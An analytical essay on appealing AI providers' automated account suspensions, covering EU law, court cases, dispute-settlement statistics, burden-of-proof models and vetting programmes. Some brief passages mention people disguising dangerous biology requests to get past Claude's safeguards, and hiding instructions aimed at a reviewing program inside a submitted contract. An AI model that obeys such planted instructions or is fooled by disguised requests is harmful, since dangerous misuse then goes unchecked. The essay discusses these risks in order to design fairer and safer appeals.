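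The data protection part matters more here and has moved more slowly. The Council's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026) in February. Parliament was still working on the proposal in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two parts as having "diverged sharply". The existing GDPR articles still applied unchanged at that point.

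Steptoe expects the proposal to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. Under the Commission's draft, a company could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make automatic suspensions easier for AI providers to justify, though suspended users could still contest them. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might try to refuse a request on that ground if the user is plainly gathering evidence for an appeal.

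A third change could affect private services most. Under the proposal, information would count as personal data for the company holding it only if that company had the means to identify the person. If an employer sent a provider only a severity score and a pseudonym, the provider could say that the score wasn't personal data in its hands. The employee would then have no GDPR rights against the provider and would have to go to the employer.

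### A user who went to court

The Dutch researcher Danny Mekić used both laws against X (formerly Twitter). In October 2023, X's automated systems restricted the visibility of his account after he posted about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse material. The systems had apparently misclassified the post as harmful content.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled in Mekić's favour twice in July 2024. In the data protection case, it found that the restriction was an automated decision with a significant effect, partly because Mekić used the account professionally. It ordered X to explain the decision and rejected X's general appeal to trade secrets. In the other case, it held that X had broken its contract with a paying subscriber and had provided neither a proper statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA nor an effective contact point. The court also considered the clause X had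 relied on, which let it limit access at will, unfair to consumers.

X's error resembles the one the recruiter reported. The rulings show that a court may treat a mistaken restriction as significant even if the person can still log in. However, they come from one first-instance court. X is also an online platform that could read the disputed post, and nobody had to argue about whether it was a host.

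The case also took nine months and two sets of proceedings, even though the claimant knew the field well. A complaint to a data protection authority is free but may not be faster. Most people who lose a chatbot subscription will neither sue nor file a complaint.

### When only the contract is left

A customer outside these laws has to rely on the contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to suspend individuals only if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that a listed ground applies, such as a breach of its policies or a risk of harm. OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn people before it terminates their accounts, so that they can export their data, except in cases such as likely damage. Users can sue in their local courts under local law.

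People who use the same services for business get much less protection from their contract. California law governs it, they have to sue in San Francisco, and OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what they paid for the service over the previous year, whichever is larger. API customers have a separate business agreement. The DSA still applies when a contract chooses California law. It protects companies as well as individuals and applies to any covered service offered to users in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

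In the United States, every customer's rights depend mostly on the contract, and technology companies usually reserve a broad right to suspend accounts. No general federal law entitles a suspended customer to reasons, a human reviewer or an appeal, although lenders must explain why they refuse credit. Social media companies have also defeated many lawsuits over bans by invoking the First Amendment or Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services when they remove material in good faith. The law is unsettled on how far either would protect an AI provider. A 2021 Texas law requires large social networks to hear appeals, but it applies to services whose main purpose is letting users post and communicate with one another, so it doesn't cover chatbots.

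### Which duties bind which service

The table applies all this to a suspension. The GDPR column assumes that the decision is automated and has a significant effect.

| Service | DSA: terms and reasons (Articles 14 and 17) | DSA: complaints and settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | GDPR: human review and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with chat history | Article 14 for search; Article 17 probably, if chat history counts as hosting | Yes for published GPTs; doubtful for private chats | Yes |
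| API with 30-day logs kept for monitoring | Unsettled, because the customer may not have requested the storage | No | Individuals only |
| API with ZDR, including customer-held records | Probably neither | No | Individuals only, and only for data that still exists |
| Incognito Chat | Probably neither for the chat itself | No | Little to request, since Meta can't link a chat to a person |

No court has ruled on most of these entries. The entry on chat history is the most likely to change, because so many people use ChatGPT that somebody will eventually sue over a closed account and cite Article 17. A ruling in that person's favour would help ordinary subscribers, but the court would probably rely on stored conversations, which a ZDR customer doesn't have.

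The suspended security firm is in the worst position in the table. It is a company, so the GDPR's rights on automated decisions don't protect it. It uses an API that stores nothing, so the DSA probably doesn't either. Even if the hospital test was lawful and the classifier was wrong, the firm's right to a reason, a reviewer or a deadline would depend on what it negotiated with the provider before the suspension.

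## Who has to prove what

Suppose the security firm has negotiated a right of appeal, and a reviewer is considering its appeal. The provider sends the label "cyber abuse, high severity". The firm sends its contract and the hospital's letter but withholds the prompt, which it promised the hospital not to disclose. The reviewer concludes that misuse and honest work are about equally likely. The result then depends on which side has to prove its case.

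In law, the *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The party with the *burden of persuasion* must convince the decision-maker or lose. The *standard of proof* is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not, while a criminal court must be close to certain of guilt to convict.

The provider met a burden of production when it sent the label. If it also has the burden of persuasion and the standard is "more likely than not", the firm gets its account back, because even odds don't meet that standard. If the firm has the burden of persuasion, it stays suspended on the same evidence.

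### What the Digital Services Act leaves open

The Act's duty to give users the facts and grounds for a restriction is close to a burden of production. But the Act doesn't say who loses if the evidence is missing when somebody reviews the decision. Platforms must engage in good faith with settlement bodies, though the Act doesn't list what they must hand over.

The settlement bodies have had to decide for themselves who must prove what. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), ten of them jointly say that each party must substantiate its own claims. A platform that says it acted on a user's behaviour, and not on anything the user posted, should produce evidence specific to that case. A user who says a platform ignored a report should show that they filed one. If a platform refuses to cooperate without good reason, the bodies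 will go ahead with the case anyway and may count the refusal against the platform.

These are the views of the bodies themselves, which asked regulators to confirm many of them. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared by outside researchers and published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information as one of five main problem areas.

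### How Appeals Centre Europe decides a case

Appeals Centre Europe takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), a case runs as follows:

1. The user fills in a form, free of charge.
2. The Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope.
3. It asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform suspended an account, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules.
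4. If the content arrives, a reviewer compares it with the platform's own rules and either upholds or overturns the decision.
5. If the content hasn't arrived after 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without deciding who was right.

A ruling under step 5 is a *default decision*, in which a party loses because it did not supply the material needed for a review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* allow one only when the platform has not provided information and the Centre therefore cannot tell whether the platform was right.

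The same rules let a reviewer uphold a removal because the post broke a different rule from the one the platform cited. A user can therefore disprove the stated reason and still lose the appeal. If an AI provider's reviewer did this, the provider should at least tell the customer the new reason and give them a chance to answer it.

The Centre took 65 days on average to rule, and its rulings don't bind the platform. It doesn't cover any AI service. Even if it did, it would probably turn the security firm away, because its rules exclude disputes about platforms' cybersecurity policies.

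### How often platforms lose

During the year covered by the report, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 of them eligible and made 10,285 decisions. The table divides the decisions by type. The report doesn't give the number of default decisions about accounts, but subtracting the other types leaves roughly 5,000.

| What the user disputed | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
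|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended their account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed their post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post they considered harmful | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Default decisions made up 72% of the total. If every ruling for a user counts as a reversal, platforms lost 88% of cases, but they lost only 59% of those in which somebody looked at the content. The gap is much wider for users with suspended accounts, who won about 98% of their rulings but only 35% of those that followed a review.

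The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content. The 35% isn't a reliable error rate either, because it comes from fewer than 3% of the account rulings and the platforms determined which cases those were. They may have found it easiest to supply the content when the violation was obvious. The share of disputed suspensions that were wrong could be anywhere from about 1%, if the platforms were right in every case nobody reviewed, to 98%, if they were wrong in all of them.

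The overall 59% is weak evidence about suspensions, because most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up. The Centre can view such a post through the user's link even if the platform sends nothing, but a suspended user usually can't provide a working link.

Defaults have also become more common. According to RTÉ, they made up around two-thirds of the rulings for users in the Centre's first report, which covered the period up to August 2025. In the latest report, they made up 81%. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, which probably explains much of the increase.

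Figures from User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, show a similar gap. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms lost 84.4% of the body's concluded cases, but 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Two of the paper's five authors work for User Rights. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was expected to supply, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of these favoured the user.

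In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform reversed its own decision at an early stage. Such a reversal is better evidence of a mistake than a default is, because the platform had a chance to review its decision and changed it. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia recorded such reversals in only 16 of its 165 concluded cases.

A user who wins by default may still not get their account back. Eder and colleagues found that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. A default win also gives a reluctant platform no argument that its decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users frustrated with the process.

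Some platforms tell the Centre that they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. Others send only the short biography from the user's profile. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said that platforms often blame "operational limitations" for not sending the content, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*.

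In October 2025, YouTube cited privacy, saying that the Centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first content. The agreement solved the problem because YouTube still had the videos and comments, whereas a ZDR provider that signed the same agreement would have nothing to send.

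### A provider that promised not to keep the text

A default rule puts pressure on a platform that has the disputed post but doesn't send it. The rule can't make a zero-data-retention provider produce a prompt that no longer exists and that the customer wanted deleted.

If such a provider lost every appeal by default, any suspended user could get their account back by appealing. In the made-up service, if everyone appealed, this rule would restore the 95 misusers along with the 100 or so honest accounts. It would encourage misusers to choose ZDR accounts and providers to stop offering them.

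A fee might discourage some of these appeals. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute resolution. Users paid a noticeable fee and got it back only if they won, and the providers' decisions became more accurate. The game's rulings were binding, unlike those under the Act.

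In practice, all eleven certified bodies are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry partnership of platforms, argue that this rewards bodies for handling more cases. Their concern also applies to default decisions, which the ODS Network expects platforms to pay for. But a user fee large enough to deter a criminal business might also deter an honest two-person firm.

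The provider still shares responsibility for the missing evidence. It designed the service, decided which records to keep, and chose to suspend an account because of a label. If its privacy promise excused it from producing any evidence, ZDR customers would have no real way to appeal.

Some social platforms have made a similar argument, telling the settlement bodies that data protection law requires them to delete account data after six months, so they can't deal with older disputes. The ODS Network replied that platforms count violations against users for much longer. It proposed that platforms keep the material that led to a permanent suspension for at least 360 days.

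A zero-data-retention (ZDR) provider couldn't keep prompts for 360 days, but it could keep the flag, the classifier's version and test results, and a signed receipt that reveals none of the text. It would be fair to rule against a provider by default if it couldn't produce these records, but not just because it had deleted the prompt as promised.

### Three ways to divide the burden

**The provider justifies every lasting restriction.** The provider wrote the rule, trained the classifier and imposed the suspension, and it is also a party to the customer's dispute. Social media platforms are in the same position. *Unpacking content moderation* (Goanta and Ortolani, 2022) describes them as the regulators, judges and enforcers of content moderation, and points out that they are often parties to the dispute as well. It is reasonable to expect a company with this much power to show that it used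 it correctly.

An honest customer may also be unable to prove that they did not intend an attack. If the provider loses an appeal whenever its evidence is weak, it has a reason to improve its classifiers and records, which customers cannot do.

Only about 49% of the flags in the made-up service are correct, so under a "more likely than not" standard, the provider would lose every case that rested on a single flag, including all 95 cases against real misusers.

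**The user proves the work is legitimate.** The firm holds nearly all the evidence, so it can settle the matter far more easily than the provider can. Courts sometimes assign the burden of proof for this reason. In England, for example, a driver charged with driving without a licence has to prove that they had one. A firm doing authorised testing should normally have a letter from its client, and asking for it seems a small demand if the alternative might be an attack on a hospital.

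This works for a firm with good records and permission to share them, but a firm that lacks either could lose despite being innocent. The provider would also never have to show that its classifier works. After the faulty update in the made-up service, about 999 honest customers would each have had to prove their innocence, and none of their appeals would have required the provider to look for the fault.

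Under a staged burden of proof, the provider first shows that the signal is valid, meaning that this account sent a request at this time, a particular version of the classifier flagged it, and that version had no known fault. The provider also shows that it has tested the classifier on similar work. The user then answers with whatever evidence they can share, such as a contract, proof that a key was stolen, or the prompt itself.

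US courts decide many job discrimination cases in stages. The employee first presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to offer evidence of another reason for its decision. This moves only the burden of production to the employer, because the employee still has the burden of persuading the court that discrimination occurred. When a user appeals a safety block, the provider should have the burden of persuasion, at least if the restriction lasts, because the provider is making the accusation.

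This suits a private service best, because neither side has to produce something it never had. If the provider had no test results, it would lose at the first stage, before the firm disclosed anything about the hospital. If the firm didn't answer, the provider's evidence would be unchallenged, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether it was strong enough.

The test has to include honest users who do the same kind of work as the firm. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of misusers and only 0.1% of honest accounts overall, but half of all honest penetration testers. A flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by 950 for an account picked at random, but by only 1.9 for one that does penetration testing. If 5% of the accounts that request attack code for such work are misusing the service, a flag raises the probability of misuse from 5% to about 9%. A provider that cited only its 0.1%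 error rate would have shown almost nothing about whether the firm is misusing the service.

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) provider can't use its customers' prompts to measure how often its classifier flags authorised testing, but it could pay authorised testers to write realistic prompts or ask them to donate old ones. If the classifier flagged half of those, the reviewer would know to give the flag little weight.

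### How sure the reviewer should be

A "more likely than not" standard is appropriate only if suspending an honest user and restoring a misuser are equally bad mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of misuse, *L* the loss to an honest user if the restriction stays, and *H* the harm the restriction prevents if the user is a misuser.

Keeping the restriction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, because the user might be honest. Lifting it has an expected cost of p × H. The restriction is worth keeping when the second cost is larger, which happens when

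p > L / (L + H).

If L = 1 and H = 1, the threshold is 50%, so a flag that is right 49% of the time falls just short. If H = 9 instead, the threshold drops to 10%, and the same flag is more than enough. But with a 10% threshold, up to nine in ten restricted users may be honest.

A provider that chooses H can easily abuse the formula. Setting H = 999 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, which would justify almost any suspension. H should include only the harm that this restriction would prevent and a milder one would not. If a misuser could continue with a new account or another company's model, H is smaller than the harm of the attack itself.

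L also depends on the circumstances. Losing access for a day does the security firm little harm at the start of a month-long test but a great deal the day before its report is due.

### What a refusal to share shows

The more often honest users refuse to show their prompts, the less reason a reviewer has to treat the firm's refusal as a sign of guilt.

Suppose a reviewer has 200 flagged accounts, of which 100 belong to honest users and 100 to people misusing the service, so the probability of misuse starts at 50%. The reviewer asks all the users for their prompts. Of the honest users, 60% decline because of client contracts, missing logs or a wish for privacy. Of the misusers, 95% decline.

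| | Decline | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 60 | 40 |
| Misusers | 95 | 5 |
| Probability of misuse | 95 / 155 ≈ 61% | 5 / 45 ≈ 11% |

Silence raises the probability of misuse only from 50% to about 61%. Agreeing to share the logs lowers it from 50% to 11%, even before the reviewer reads them. In practice the drop would be smaller if misusers could send doctored logs, which is another reason to want signed records.

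The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often wrongly blocked customers refuse to share their prompts. If only 10% of honest users refused, a refusal would raise the probability to about 90%. Honest users would refuse less often if they could black out irrelevant parts or show the prompt to someone their client trusts. A provider should make sharing easy before it draws conclusions from a refusal.

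### A one-day pause and a permanent closure

Suppose the firm declines to share its prompt, and the reviewer's estimate rises from 50% to 61%. The provider is deciding whether to pause the account for one day or close it permanently.

A pause does relatively little harm to an honest firm and could stop an attack in progress. With L = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 10%. The original 50% was well above that, so the provider could pause the account without asking for the prompt or drawing any conclusion from the refusal.

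Closure could drive away the firm's clients, so suppose L = 20. A milder measure, such as blocking only the firm's cybersecurity requests, might provide much of the safety benefit. If closure prevents only 5 more units of harm, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%, and 61% isn't enough. The reviewer would need further evidence at least 2.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest firm. A statement from the hospital that it had never hired the firm would easily be strong enough, but a second flag from the same classifier might not be, because the classifier could be making the same mistake again.

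With these numbers, the firm's silence affects neither decision. It would matter only if the threshold lay between 50% and 61%.

If the provider suspected something much more harmful, such as work on a biological weapon, and closing the account would prevent 80 units of harm, the threshold for closure would fall to 20% and the original estimate would be enough to justify it. The provider would then need to explain why it expected closure to prevent so much harm, since a determined misuser might use another service.

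The provider could also avoid the 80% threshold by renewing a one-day pause every morning. Each pause would seem minor on its own, but after a few weeks the firm would have lost its clients anyway. The rules should therefore limit the total length of pauses. Once that limit is reached, the provider should have to meet the standard for closure or restore the account.

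## Who can review a case the provider cannot read

A burden of proof determines how a reviewer should decide when the evidence is insufficient, but the reviewer would make fewer mistakes with better evidence. In the hospital case, the best evidence is the tester's prompt. The firm could show it to the provider's staff or to an outside reviewer, or a second program could reread it inside an enclave. The provider could also vet the firm before the firm sends any prompts, so that a later flag counts for less.

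| Who judges | Who sees the prompt | Errors they can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff, with the user's permission | The staff | Most errors about what the text said or what it was for | Privacy, including other people's |
| An independent reviewer | Only the reviewer | The same | Fees, delay and finding someone both sides trust |
| A second program in the enclave | Nobody | Misread text; mistakes about permission only if it also gets the documents | It may repeat the first mistake |
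| Staff who vet users in advance | Nobody | None afterwards, but it prevents some blocks | Paperwork, and people who don't qualify |

### Showing the prompt to the provider

OpenAI lets ZDR customers choose to share material when they appeal, but a customer who will otherwise lose the account doesn't have much of a choice. Under the GDPR, consent isn't freely given if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. The GDPR protects only human beings, but the test makes sense for firms too. A provider can meet it by deciding the appeal on whatever evidence the customer is willing to show, instead of refusing to open the appeal until it gets the log. A firm that keeps its prompt private may still lose, because a contract and a letter prove less on their own.

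The firm also can't consent for the hospital. The psychologists whose clinical notes set off Microsoft's self-harm filter would have a worse problem, since the notes describe patients who don't know about the appeal. European law restricts the use of health data but makes an exception for legal claims, including some out-of-court procedures. It is doubtful that a complaint to a software company counts. An employee who pasted their employer's code into a personal account would have to show the code to the AI company, and perhaps admit to the employer that they had pasted it, so some honest people in that position will prefer to lose the account.

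Redaction solves part of the problem, because the firm could replace the X-ray server's address with "server 4" and let the provider's reviewer read the rest of the prompt. The reviewer couldn't tell whether server 4 belonged to the hospital, but the hospital could. If the firm's software had made a separate commitment to the address when it sent the prompt, the hospital could open that commitment and check the address against the list of systems in the test. It could then tell the provider whether server 4 was on the list. The provider would need to find the hospital's phone number itself, because a criminal could supply an accomplice's number.

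Once the provider has a copy, its promises may not be enough to protect the text. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI challenged the order and said that only a small legal and security team could open the material. VentureBeat reported that the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). But if one of those customers had attached a log to an appeal, OpenAI would have had a copy that a court could ask for.

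Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, makes the same point about enclaves. Once a chat leaves an enclave for human review, a court can demand it, a hacker can steal it or an employee can misuse it. Barczentewicz mainly objects to software that sends chats out automatically, because users can't know in advance which words will trigger it. An appeal avoids that uncertainty because the user decides what to send, but the chat is just as exposed afterwards.

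A provider should therefore set limits on its use of the log before the customer sends it. It could promise to use the log only for this appeal, keep it out of training data and delete it a month after the ruling. It should also explain what it will do if the log reveals a different violation. Other customers will learn not to appeal if the firm loses its account because the log shows two testers sharing a password, but the provider can't reasonably ignore a log that shows an attack on a second hospital.

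### An independent reviewer who returns only a verdict

An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the prompt and tell the provider only whether it fits the authorised work.

Courts already have something similar for secret evidence. Britain has used *special advocates* since the late 1990s in cases such as deportations on national security grounds. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees evidence withheld from the person it is used against and argues on that person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, and so may never hear an innocent explanation. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people detained on secret evidence must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions.

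In those cases the state holds the secret, but in the hospital case the firm holds it, and the provider accusing the firm can't see the evidence. This removes the special advocate's worst difficulty, because the firm can explain every line of the prompt to the reviewer. But the reviewer hears only the firm's explanation, and nobody from the provider can point out that the third request makes no sense for an X-ray server. If either side needs a special advocate here, it is the provider, which could appoint an outside expert to read the prompt under the same duty of secrecy and argue for the suspension. A cheaper option is for the provider to send the reviewer written questions about the signs that usually separate a test from an attack.

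A closer model is a judge who privately reads documents that one side calls privileged, because there too the party with the secret gives it to a neutral person. But a judge can punish a party for holding back pages and a private reviewer can't, so the reviewer would have to rely on signed receipts and message counts to guard against omissions.

The reviewer should pick from a few fixed answers, such as "consistent with the authorisation", "inconsistent" and "impossible to tell", since a written explanation could reveal the hospital's weak points. These answers give the provider little basis for judging the reviewer's work, so it could have a second reviewer read one case in ten without knowing the first answer, and count how often the two agree.

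Confidentiality also needs an exception for emergencies. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI deserve similar protection to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. But he also said that OpenAI, which he runs, might pass the most critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, to human reviewers. An outside reviewer who finds plans for a real attack should be able to warn somebody, and the firm should know this before it shares anything.

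The hardest part may be finding the reviewers. Few people can tell an authorised exploit from a criminal one, and fewer still could gain a hospital's trust within days. If a review takes a specialist three hours at $200 an hour, it costs $600, which is reasonable when a firm has been suspended but far too much when a novelist has had a scene refused. A reviewer whom the provider pays by the case also has a reason to keep the provider happy. A standing panel with fixed pay and randomly assigned cases would weaken that incentive.

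### A second check inside the enclave

A second program could reread the prompt inside the enclave and release only its verdict. It would be much faster than a specialist, and no person would see the text.

The second program's value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier has wrongly flagged 100 honest accounts, and the second program wrongly flags only 1% of honest requests in general. If its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, it would clear about 99 of the 100. If both programs learned from the same examples, it might clear only 30, because the requests that fooled the classifier are the ones that look most like attacks. A provider should therefore test the second program on requests the classifier got wrong, since high accuracy on ordinary requests shows very little about how it will handle these.

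*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models from the same developer were more likely to do this. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a rival company's model as the reviewer may help less than one would expect. The study didn't test appeals, but its result is a reason to doubt that better models alone will solve this problem.

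A program that works differently from the one that blocked the prompt could make different mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and judges a text against it. An ordinary classifier instead learns the rule from labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate.

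The work from 2026 contains little that is directly about appeals. Shiina and colleagues' investigator handled only one simple leak. Luo and colleagues' encrypted check failed on permissions and didn't reason about a contract.

The second program would benefit most from information the classifier didn't have. If the firm also puts the contract and the list of authorised systems into the enclave, the program can check whether the target's address is on the list without guessing anyone's intentions. The firm could forge the list or hide instructions to the program in the contract, so the enclave should first check that the hospital signed both. Even then, the program could establish only that the test covered the target.

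None of this counts as the human review that European law sometimes requires. An employee who reads "second check: misuse confirmed" and clicks "approve" has hardly more information than one who sees only the original label. A provider could avoid most of this problem by letting the second program lift a restriction but never confirm one. A person would then review the cases of customers it didn't clear.

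### Vetting users in advance

A flag is less likely to indicate misuse when the user has been vetted. In the earlier example, where the classifier flags half of all honest penetration testers, a flag raised the probability of misuse from 5% to about 9%. If vetting reduced the initial probability to 0.5%, the same flag would raise it to only about 1%.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals, who may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks, is only for organisations. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates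 and redacted evidence of recent work. It must also run background checks and use phishing-resistant logins. The highest tier covers systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

The two-person firm in the hospital case could pass if both people have certificates. But if it applied only after Claude blocked its work on a Monday, it couldn't expect approval by Friday. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks and has recently taken longer. The separate approval for client work takes about another week.

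Anthropic's programme is still hard to combine with ZDR. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded ZDR organisations unless they contacted sales. The coding tool Cursor turned ZDR off for requests to Anthropic's cyber-verified models, according to its *Cyber Safeguards*. An exemption lets some members keep ZDR, but it doesn't cover client work. By default, Anthropic wants people to be able to review automated flags, so a ZDR firm that joins to avoid false positives may have to give up the privacy ZDR provides.

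OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. According to *OpenAI Daybreak - Trusted Access*, individuals can apply for the Blue tier, which loosens the checks for defensive work on some models. Only business and enterprise organisations can apply for Red, which covers advanced security assessments. With explicit permission, members may test systems they don't own, which seems to include those at a client's hospital, but they can't give the client access to Daybreak. Approval doesn't include ZDR, but a customer can have both. OpenAI requires ZDR projects to set up Private Safety Processing for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model.

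Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations, which must have a research purpose that matches their institution's mission and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a specialised model for approved business customers and academic labs at US universities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology checks this year but still sent virology and toxicology questions to a weaker model. It said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology and promised a vetting programme to fix this.

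| | Anthropic: cybersecurity | OpenAI: cybersecurity | OpenAI: biology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can individuals apply? | Lowest tier only | Blue tier only | No |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration; proof of skill for offensive work | Identity and a hardware security key for individuals; a company review for organisations | Institution, research purpose, controls on staff |
| Compatible with ZDR? | With an exemption, for internal work | Yes, with an extra requirement for GPT-6 Cyber | The terms don't settle it |
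| If refused | Reapply after seven days | Try again if the system offers it | The terms set out no appeal |

Freelancers who do authorised attacks for a living can't get the tier meant for that work from either company. Anthropic also doesn't give Red Team Access to a new firm with no accreditation or credited discovery. It considers whether a government could compel access to the tools, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and only to people aged 18 or over. Vetting doesn't help a novelist, or the recruiter who pasted in candidates' CVs and had no reason to apply for a cybersecurity programme.

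Challenging a refusal is difficult. One security researcher, already in Anthropic's programme, passed OpenAI's identity check but couldn't get into its cybersecurity programme. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support staff replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals" and that they couldn't explain the result. The researcher reports that a colleague got in after several tries on different devices, which, if accurate, suggests a technical fault. OpenAI now allows another attempt when the verification system offers one, but Support still can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

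OpenAI made at least one such mistake on a larger scale when it removed Blue access from some accounts after a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and told the users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Anthropic's seven-day rule has the same weakness, because a new application doesn't oblige anyone to say whether the first decision was wrong. Both companies can also withdraw access they have granted, and OpenAI's biology terms let it do so at its "sole discretion".

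Privacy doesn't justify any of this, because an application contains certificates and company records, not prompts, and the provider has the whole file. It could tell a rejected firm which document didn't meet the requirements and have a second employee decide the appeal, even if it can't read any of the prompts the firm later sends.

### Would easier appeals help abusers?

Misusers can appeal too, and some would write convincing appeals, because people who can disguise a dangerous request in a prompt can also disguise it in an appeal form. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. They had evaded its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for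 possible bioweapon research*, but Anthropic doesn't know what they intended. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* relays the company's warning that bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research.

A provider can reduce the damage by limiting repeat appeals. Suppose reviewers wrongly restore 5% of misusers and correctly restore 70% of honest customers, and each new appeal goes to a fresh reviewer whose errors are independent. A misuser with ten appeals has a 40% chance of getting back in. With two appeals, a misuser's chance is just under 10% and an honest customer's is 91%. Real reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, so a second appeal would help honest customers less than these figures suggest. A sensible rule would allow one appeal, and another if the customer has new evidence.

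OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process may lead to action against the user. A provider should confine that threat to abuses such as forging documents, or an honest firm with weak evidence may decide that appealing is too risky. The provider can also restore an account in stages, leaving biology or exploit requests blocked until the reviewer is confident. A misuser with a stolen credit card may find it easier to open a new account than to submit documents for review.

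Providers can also reduce the number of honest people who need to appeal by testing classifiers on prompts that customers have agreed to donate. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen honest prompts, the provider can be about 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of such prompts. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.) The provider needs a separate sample for each kind of work, such as penetration testing, medicine or fiction. Members of Anthropic's vetting programme already let the company retain their prompts, so it may have a useful sample of security work if its terms allow this use. But vetted firms probably differ from freelancers, and a classifier that works well on donated prompts could still fail on those customers won't share.

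### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the infection cleared up. But the father's phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and two days later Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the New York Times in 2022 and called him Mark, wrote that he lost his email, his phone number and more than a decade of photos.

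Mark explained the infection in an appeal, but Google denied the appeal within days. The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, and Google refused again. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and that they had later found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it must have been an innocent family moment.

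Google's staff could see the pictures and still made a mistake, so seeing the content wasn't enough. The doctor's messages explained why the photos existed, and the police had investigated the father, which Google couldn't do. The same mistake could happen under OpenAI's ZDR terms, which make an exception for such images. Meta's Incognito Chat avoided the problem at launch by accepting only text.

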